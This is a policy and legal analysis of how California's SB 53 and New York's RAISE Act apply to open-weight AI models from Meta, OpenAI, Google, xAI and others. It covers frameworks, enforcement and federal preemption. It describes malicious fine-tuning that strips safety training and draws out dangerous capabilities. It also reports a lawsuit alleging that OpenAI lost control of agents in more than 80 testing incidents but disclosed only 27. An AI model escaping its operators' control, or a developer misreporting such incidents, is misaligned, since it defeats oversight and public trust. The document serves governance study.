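Meta directs readers to the model card for detailed results, and the card may contain the missing items, since model cards routinely list languages, outputs and licence terms. Unsloth's page for its compressed copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, lists English as the language, images and text as inputs, and text as the output, but a third party's labels can't fulfil Meta's duty. If Meta's card contains everything, the company could remove any doubt about its location by copying it to the research site, where it already keeps the model's evaluation methodology.

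These gaps breach the duty to publish a transparency report only if training Muse Spark Open took more than 10^26 operations, which looks unlikely, though the announcement doesn't rule it out. According to Fortune, Meta said in April that its new methods could match the abilities of its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing, but that efficiency claim doesn't show how much computing Meta used to train Muse Spark.

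Meta is probably a large frontier developer whatever the answer for this model. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company trained Muse Wonder at its "gigawatt-scale" Prometheus data centre, on larger base models than Muse Spark's. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 2 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a full gigawatt would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Meta may have used only part of the site, but a long training run there could still easily pass the threshold. As a large frontier developer, Meta would need a framework, and the ban on false statements about complying with it could apply to its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

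### Did the open model meet the April standard?

Additional safety training is the only measure in the announcement that addresses the loss of Meta's hosted safeguards. Meta says it did this training because open weights have their own considerations. It reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but doesn't specify in the announcement whether it measured them on the model as released or on versions that testers had fine-tuned.

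Under Meta's April framework, a version of a model with only minor changes keeps the earlier version's risk rating. Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk before mitigation. If Muse Spark 1.2 was too, and the October framework kept the April rules, Meta could publish it only with mitigations that reduced the risk to moderate and withstood realistic attacks from people able to train the model further.

The model could have passed in three ways. Meta's tests may have shown that Muse Spark 1.2, even after fine-tuning for a dangerous subject, couldn't contribute substantially to any threat scenario. This would be surprising so soon after version 1.1, unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge in between or the earlier rating depended on tools that came with the hosted service. Alternatively, the new safety training may have survived attempts to remove it. That would be an important technical result, since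 methods for making refusals permanent have so far been unreliable, and one would expect Meta to publish the evidence. Finally, the October framework may be less strict about open releases than April's was.

Meta has made the model easy to modify. On the day of the release, PyTorch published support for fine-tuning it and for training it with reinforcement learning, and Meta invited developers to use those tools in its announcement. The model also runs on two high-end desktop computers, so users don't need a cloud company that might notice misuse. Tests on modified versions are therefore more relevant, because modifying the model on private machines is one of the uses Meta intended.

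A full evaluation report could settle the matter if it gave the model's scores before and after hostile fine-tuning, described how much computing and expertise the testers used, and identified any outside testers. Meta promised the report "soon" but gave no date. Neither law sets a deadline for an additional report like this, but in April Meta had said it would update a report "promptly" when a closed model becomes an open one. Anyone who downloaded the weights on the first day did so without the full report.

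## What have other open-weight developers published?

OpenAI, Google and xAI have all published model weights and have safety frameworks in force. Only OpenAI's framework names SB 53, none names the RAISE Act, and only Google's contains a rule about publishing weights. Mistral and the leading Chinese open-weight developers do not appear to have published frameworks. They probably don't need one under either law, because their models appear to fall below the computing threshold.

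### OpenAI's framework for SB 53

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. The company identifies the document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The older Preparedness Framework, whose wording was at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, remains in use.

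OpenAI's two documents cover different models. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a computing threshold. The newer document, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53, covers frontier models as SB 53 defines them and also models that pose "systemic risk" under EU law, where the computing threshold is a tenth as high. It could therefore cover an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for SB 53 to apply.

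OpenAI's new framework has no specific rule for publishing weights. OpenAI promises mitigations that take account of "the model's release and distribution strategy", and it won't deploy a model while the remaining risk is too high. That limit on deployment would also apply to releasing weights. But OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring after launch to learn whether it needs further safeguards, and its automated detection and human review can't cover use on other people's machines.

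In its framework, OpenAI treats one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. A company that hosts its model can respond when that happens. Nobody can recall openly released weights, which is a reason for their developers to leave a wide safety margin at the start.

OpenAI also promises to update the report for a model subject to EU law if something has materially undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk. If OpenAI launched such a model behind filters and later published its weights, this promise would probably require an updated report, even where SB 53 and the RAISE Act didn't.

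### The gpt-oss fine-tuning tests

OpenAI's most relevant work on open weights predates both laws. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable language models, the larger of which is gpt-oss-120b. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not add mitigations or revoke access after release.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the Preparedness Framework's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

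In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models on tests of dangerous capability.

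The altered models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the High level in both areas. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High either. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already did as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues said the release might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities, but found no substantial advance. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

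This is good evidence for the first question, because few attackers could match the training system and expertise that OpenAI used. OpenAI also had external experts review the method. But the tests were narrower than the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, because they did not cover radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model that escapes its user's control. They also measured only what skilled people could get out of the model in mid-2025, which is a lower bound by the principle in OpenAI's later framework.

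The comparison with other open models would matter less under the state laws, because OpenAI could offer it only as a reason for accepting a frontier model's risk.

A release like this depends on the model being too weak to do serious harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review by the research organisation SaferAI, notes that safety cases for frontier models typically make such inability arguments. These arguments also suit open weights best, provided the testers have tried hard to add the missing ability. They fail once a model is capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI has treated some of its hosted models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. To publish the weights of a model that capable, it would have to argue that its safeguards can withstand attempts to remove them, which is much harder to show.

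OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the tests on a later open model. In April 2026, it released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal data in text. There is less reason to run a weapons test on a model with such a narrow purpose. OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss, and the most recent entries in its list of releases, from late September to early November 2026, are for hosted models and products. Meta has since added a similar test to its framework.

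### Google's exception for open releases

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 April 2026. Google doesn't present it as a response to SB 53, and it refers to the law only through a footnote link to Anthropic's page about Anthropic's compliance. This isn't necessarily a defect, because a framework doesn't have to name the law.

Google sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations could contribute to severe harm. If a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, Google requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it deploys the model externally. Google must also secure the weights, usually to a recommended standard, but it need not meet that standard if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights "outweigh the risks".

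The exception also covers a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and even one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google recommends stricter security for both kinds of model. It gives no test results or other criteria for weighing the benefits against the risks. Such a general statement is more likely to satisfy California's law than New York's, which has stricter wording.

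The requirement that remaining risk be acceptable still applies to an open release, and it is probably hard to meet. Google's list of possible safeguards includes safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixes for newly found jailbreaks. Only the safety training carries over to a downloaded copy, and Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove safeguards.

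However, a competitor's model could make the requirement easier to meet. Google assesses whether a model helps attackers do more than they could without generative AI, a baseline similar to the one in the state laws. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though, Google may consider what other public models can do. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk, and neither state law forbids that reasoning.

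The framework may also allow some open releases without a new assessment. Google assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Publishing the weights of a hosted model adds no capability, so it doesn't trigger a second assessment. A version with weaker refusals but the same capabilities might not trigger one either.

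Google's definition of a frontier model raises a different problem for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. A model qualifies only if its general capabilities are near or above those of Google's other models. Gemma models are smaller than Google's leading Gemini models, so they usually won't qualify. The statutes instead use a fixed threshold for training compute. If Google trained a Gemma model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations while its best Gemini model was far more capable, both laws would treat the Gemma model as a frontier model and require a framework that covers it, but Google's own definition might leave it out. Google says it may check non-frontier models to see whether they need a full assessment, which only partly addresses this gap.

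*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the stronger security standard and a new lower tier of risk but calls the governance section thin. It also notes that v3.1 was the first version Google published without a press release. The more important point under SB 53 is that Google gives a reason for only one of the six changes it lists. Google says that change, the stronger security standard, protects against insiders and attackers not backed by a state.

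### xAI's two frameworks

xAI published a framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In it, xAI (2025) states that the document complies with the California law and reproduces the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. The company replaced it six months later. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) refers only to "applicable laws and regulations" and takes much of its terminology from the EU's code of practice.

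The newer version also lacks the older one's numerical limits. xAI's December version required a deployed system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. The June version refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without saying what they are, which probably does not meet SB 53's requirement on thresholds. It also gives no reason for removing the figures, although removing them looks like a material modification. xAI may have published its reasons elsewhere.

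Neither version contains a rule on releasing weights. xAI lists three main safeguards: safety training, system prompts (standing instructions xAI gives the model) and filters. Someone with the weights can leave out the last two. xAI says that in an emergency it may revoke users' access or shut a system down, but neither step affects a downloaded copy. More usefully for open weights, xAI in June added "downstream modifiers" to the people whose feedback may alert it to an incident. They may be the first to notice that an altered copy has become dangerous.

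xAI's practice has been to publish older models. In August 2025 it put Grok 2.5 on Hugging Face, and Jiang, in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, reports that Elon Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, the custom licence limits commercial derivatives.

Musk also promised to publish Grok 3 in about six months, which would have been after SB 53 took effect. Even if training it took more than 10^26 operations, xAI could argue that a model it had hosted since 2025 was no longer "new" and needed no report.

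### NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon

NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron family of open models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA manages risk, but states that the company was not then developing frontier models. The paper was written before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so it does not apply the law's definition, and its statement is now more than a year old. NVIDIA's revenue would put it in the upper tier as soon as it began training a frontier model.

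The small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining would need more than 5,000 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B NVFP4* reproduces NVIDIA's results on coding, web browsing, instruction following and long documents. NVIDIA also published its evaluation recipes so others can repeat the tests. This is more than either law requires, although they measure usefulness rather than catastrophic risk.

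The February version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to identify highly capable models before serious risks emerge. The company's general AI governance programme covers less capable models. Microsoft's open Phi models are small by design, so they would probably fall under that general programme.

Amazon has also published a framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares with eleven others, including Microsoft's and NVIDIA's. Amazon is better known for selling access to its Nova models and distributing other developers' open weights than for publishing large models of its own.

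Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, explicitly names its Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document.

### Chinese developers

Open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In its ranking for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so what they publish about risk is important whether or not a US state can require them to publish it.

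Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December, the model led other open-weight models on a progress index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

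Removing training data affects every copy of a model, but a downloader can supply the missing material. Moonshot's two scores show how much ability the removal took away, but not how easily someone could restore it. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests addressed how easily ability could be restored, and running both kinds of test would give a much better picture of the risk.

In its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek warned that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. The company also reported that R1 was safer when used with a separate risk-control system.

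Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai do not appear to have published a safety framework for either state law, or to have publicly acknowledged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Removal tests and research papers are not frameworks. However, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, agreed to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. That commitment was voluntary, and neither state can enforce it.

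### Mistral and smaller US developers

The French company Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, and it has signed the EU's code of practice. Signatories with models that pose systemic risk must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. Mistral could therefore have a framework that the public hasn't seen. If Mistral became a large frontier developer, California and New York would require it to publish its framework.

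Smaller US developers generally have much less computing power. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes its training data along with its weights, so outsiders can check how much training it did. A model the size of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would need about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold through pretraining. Ai2 does not need to publish an SB 53 report for a model like Olmo 3, but it gives outsiders information about training that neither law requires from any developer.

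### The published record, and how to read the gaps

In this table, "none found" means that we found no such public document. It doesn't mean that the developer had to publish one.

| Developer | Open-weight model or series | Framework | Published with the model | Names SB 53 or RAISE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025); Privacy Filter (April 2026) | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | For gpt-oss, a model card and a study of malicious fine-tuning | SB 53 only |
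| Google | Gemma series | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Model cards | No, apart from a link to Anthropic's SB 53 page |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | Custom licence; no safety report found | SB 53 in December 2025, neither in June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron series | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 | For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, test results and evaluation recipes | No; it predates both laws |
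| Microsoft | Phi series | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | No large general-purpose model found | Published framework | Not applicable | Not established |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | None found | Hacking scores with and without the removed material | None found |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM series | None found | Technical papers | None found |
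| Mistral | Mistral series | None found in public | Not established | None found |

No reports were due for gpt-oss and Grok 2.5 because they were released in August 2025, before reports were required. The most likely explanation for most of the other missing reports is that the models fall below the computing threshold. Being based abroad is a much weaker explanation, since neither law exempts foreign developers.

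A missing framework is harder to interpret than a missing report, because the duty to have a framework can begin with a training run that outsiders can't see. Alibaba's revenue is high enough that it would need a published framework as soon as it began to train a frontier model. Its lack of one could therefore mean either that it has no duty to publish a framework or that it is breaching that duty.

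The three frameworks in force at OpenAI, Google and xAI do not have to mention New York by 1 January 2027, but the RAISE Act may require more detail than a promise to consider a model's "distribution strategy".

### Independent reviews

No independent body appears to have scored the current documents against SB 53's ten required matters. The closest work is SaferAI's review of twelve developers' frameworks against established risk-management practice. It came out in December 2025, before OpenAI's May framework, Google's April version and xAI's June one, so its ratings don't apply to them. METR's comparison identifies elements that the policies share, such as the timing of evaluations and procedures for updates, but doesn't grade the policies. It also notes substantial differences, including NVIDIA's emphasis on the risks of particular fields of use as well as catastrophic risks.

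SaferAI gives several reasons for assessing frameworks in public. Developers may improve their frameworks to protect their reputations, regulators can look for gaps, and companies that build on a model can learn what risks they might inherit. The last reason is especially strong for open weights. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warned that some businesses would need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its hosted products. A review aimed at those businesses would have to cover which of the developer's safeguards still work after the model is downloaded, which the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI largely don't address.

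## Who enforces the duties, and could federal law displace them?

The attorneys general of California and New York enforce most of the duties by suing large frontier developers for civil penalties. Neither law lets them recall published weights. Congress has not displaced either law, although the Trump administration wants a national law to replace state AI rules.

### What a violation can cost

Both laws penalize a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a compliant version of a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, the amount depends on how severe the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

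These penalties are small for the companies concerned. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The computing for a frontier model might cost about $140 million. New York's repealed 2025 text set maximum penalties ten times as high.

The total penalty could grow if one mistake counts as many violations. Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model's weights and posts the transparency report 30 days late. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum in California is $30 million instead of $1 million. Neither law specifies how to count violations. New York's penalty for failing to register accrues "for each day", and the lack of similar wording here suggests that a late report is a single violation. California's law contains no similar evidence. It is also unclear whether New York's higher maximum applies to a second violation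 committed before a court rules on the first.

The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. If an independent laboratory with $50 million in revenue published a frontier model's weights without a transparency report, it would break both laws, but neither sets a civil penalty for that violation.

In New York, a new unit in the attorney general's office will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit was still hiring in mid-November, EconoTimes reported.

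### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sued anyone for penalties under SB 53, but he has sued OpenAI under other laws over the July hack of Hugging Face. His office served a subpoena on the company on 30 September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the department accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

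The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, restitution, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

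At $2,500 per violation, it would take 400 violations of California's Unfair Competition Law to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can become very large. The Unfair Competition Law also has no computing threshold and no minimum number of casualties. This matters because a Cal OES official had already told lawmakers that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

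The OpenAI suit concerns agents that the company ran itself, but the state could bring a similar claim over an open release. Suppose a developer posts a misleading model card for an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't apply, because the model isn't a frontier model, but the Unfair Competition Law could.

The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relates more closely to SB 53, because the group alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework. OpenAI denied this, and the attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation.

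### What other laws could add

Other laws may also close part of the gap for smaller developers. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts have long let plaintiffs sue under that term for breaches of other statutes. SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. The attorney general could therefore ask a court to order the $50 million laboratory to publish its missing report and to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The laboratory would object that lawmakers deliberately limited penalties to large developers. That objection is fair as to SB 53's own penalties, but it is less persuasive against a claim under another law because SB 53 preserves existing remedies. No court has ruled on this question.

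New York's attorney general has a similar power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law. Because that section covers repeated or persistent illegality in business, it might not apply to a laboratory that missed only one report.

A court could also order a developer to take down its own download page. That order would have to be based on another law, because the penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only for monetary penalties. It wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

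Public nuisance law might go further by making the developer pay to reduce a danger it no longer controls. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to fund the clean-up of lead paint in older homes. The companies, or businesses they had taken over, had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The state might similarly ask a developer to help pay for securing hospital computers against a model it had published. Such a case would depend heavily on what the developer knew, so its pre-release test results could become the main evidence. However, a court might find the two situations decisively different, because lead paint does harm simply by being in a house, while a model usually does harm through misuse.

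### New York's disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* section requires the statement to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main place of business and its New York offices;
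- its significant owners;
- the names and contact details of a main contact, who receives official inquiries, and two backups.

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies, which must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the previous five years. A company with a publicly traded parent lists only those who own at least 50%, so it may have nobody to list.

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information materially changes. Publishing weights under an ordinary open licence shouldn't count as a change of ownership, because the developer keeps its rights and only gives others permission to use the model. The statement's listed contents don't include whether a model's weights are public, but the office can require more information on its form. If it asked about open releases, publishing a model's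 weights could count as a material change that requires a new filing.

Registered developers also pay the office's operating costs in "pro rata" shares. The law doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on each developer's revenue or number of models. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million a year, the same amount as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

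A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus an amount equal to any unpaid share of the costs. The office can impose the daily penalty itself after a hearing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also lists a missing disclosure statement as a failure the attorney general can sue over, so the total could be higher.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It opened registration on 10 November 2026 but does not appear to have published the list by early December. Bot Mutiny noted that the state's announcement named no company that the law covers.

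The list will be evidence about open-weight developers, because only large frontier developers have to file. If Alibaba appeared on it, for example, outsiders would have good reason to think the company had trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. But a company might also file as a precaution, and the list won't show which of its models qualifies.

### Rules New York's office could add

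The office may adopt rules to implement the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples of what these requirements could cover are information gathered after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of developers' frameworks.

This power would probably allow a rule requiring developers to report a model's training compute or notify the office when they publish weights. It is much less likely to allow a ban on releasing a model, because the statute refers to reporting and publication and lawmakers removed the earlier deployment ban.

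The office does not appear to have proposed any rule about open weights. New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a proposed rule, so an ordinary rule proposed in December could not be in force when the law takes effect. The second RAISE bill would go beyond this rulemaking power by requiring audits from state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop, but the legislature would have to pass it.

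### Employees who warn about an open model

SB 53's employee protections apply more broadly than its penalties. They bind every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, and employees can enforce them without the attorney general. Because the protections refer to foundation models, they also cover warnings about models below the computing threshold.

Suppose a company that has trained a closed frontier model is about to publish the weights of a smaller one, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. A safety tester finds that the smaller model, once fine-tuned, gives expert help with making a nerve agent. The company owes no transparency report on that model, but it may not punish the tester for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. This protection applies only if the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities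 pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

If the company fires the tester anyway, the tester can sue but must show that the warning probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the tester for independent reasons. The court can grant temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees if the tester wins.

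SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only prepares the files for upload probably isn't covered. Other California whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation. A tester at a company that has never trained a frontier model isn't covered by SB 53 either, even if the company's open model is just as dangerous. SB 53 also does not list journalists or download sites among those an employee may warn.

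The protections also don't delay a release. A large frontier developer must run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If someone reports a danger in January and the company publishes the model's weights in February, the directors might not see the report until March.

The RAISE Act has no section on employees. AI workers can report anonymously through the New York attorney general's portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's general labour law, which has no special rules for AI companies, protects workers from retaliation for disclosing violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

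### Reaching a developer abroad

Even where the laws cover a foreign developer, collecting a penalty from it could be difficult. This problem could arise if a large Chinese company trained a frontier model and published the weights on Hugging Face without a framework or a transparency report.

The attorney general would first have to show that a state court has power over the company. Offering the same download to the whole world may not be enough, but having paying customers in the state would make the case much easier. The state would then have to serve the company with legal papers. If the company is in China, which does not accept service by post from abroad, this normally means going through a government office there and can take many months. Even if the state won, it might not collect any money, because courts rarely enforce another country's civil penalties. Enforcement is therefore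 a more serious threat to a company with offices, customers or bank accounts in the United States than to one that only posts files.

A US download site is easier to reach, but neither law requires it to check whether a developer has complied. An official could ask the site to remove the weights. If the state sued, the site would probably invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post. It isn't settled whether model weights count as that kind of content.

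Customer pressure may work better. A cloud company or a bank could refuse to use a frontier model unless its developer appeared on New York's public list. Neither law requires this, but it would give a foreign developer a commercial reason to register.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state statute by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* makes the same point and adds that a challenge to a state law would need further agency action or a court case. StateScoop therefore overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

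The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since they mostly require disclosure. But the commission regulates communications, and Congress probably has not given it power over AI developers.

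No court appears to have blocked either law, and in November New York was still preparing to enforce its own on schedule. Without a federal statute that overrides state AI rules, challengers would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. Besides objecting to burdens on interstate trade, they could argue that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define contested categories such as hate speech. The states would answer that a model's test results are facts about a product. That is a good answer, but it applies less well to frameworks, in which companies must explain how they judge catastrophic risk.

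Congress could pass a law that expressly overrides the state laws. The White House published recommendations for federal legislation in March 2026. A proposal called the Great American AI Act would preempt state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In mid-November it was still a discussion draft that nobody had introduced, according to StateScoop. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it.

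Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For an open-weight model, this power would be useful mainly if officials learned of the danger and persuaded a judge before the developer uploaded the weights.

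How much of either law survives would depend on how Congress worded any override. If Congress barred only state rules on how companies develop models, California could argue that developers must still publish transparency reports, because those concern release. If Congress barred all state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, it would displace most of both laws, but claims under general consumer law might survive. Both laws are severable, so a court can strike down one part and leave the rest in force. SB 53 also displaces local rules, so a California city cannot fill a gap by regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

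### Reporting under a federal standard instead

Both laws let developers choose to follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting requirement, once the state office that receives the reports has designated that standard. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Davis Polk describes New York's version as a power to approve alternative standards. Neither state's office appears to have designated one yet.

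Once an office does, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard satisfies its state-law duty to report incidents, and failing to meet it violates state law, even if the federal document is only guidance. The developer can later withdraw its declaration. The option covers only incident reports, so the developer must still publish its transparency reports and, if it is large, its framework.

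A federal standard could help open-weight developers by specifying whether they must report incidents involving copies that third parties have modified. But if the standard excluded those copies, a state office that interprets its own law as covering them could not easily deem the standard equivalent.

New York requires developers that choose this option to send its office a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. California doesn't, so Cal OES might not learn of an incident with a downloaded model unless federal officials passed the report on.
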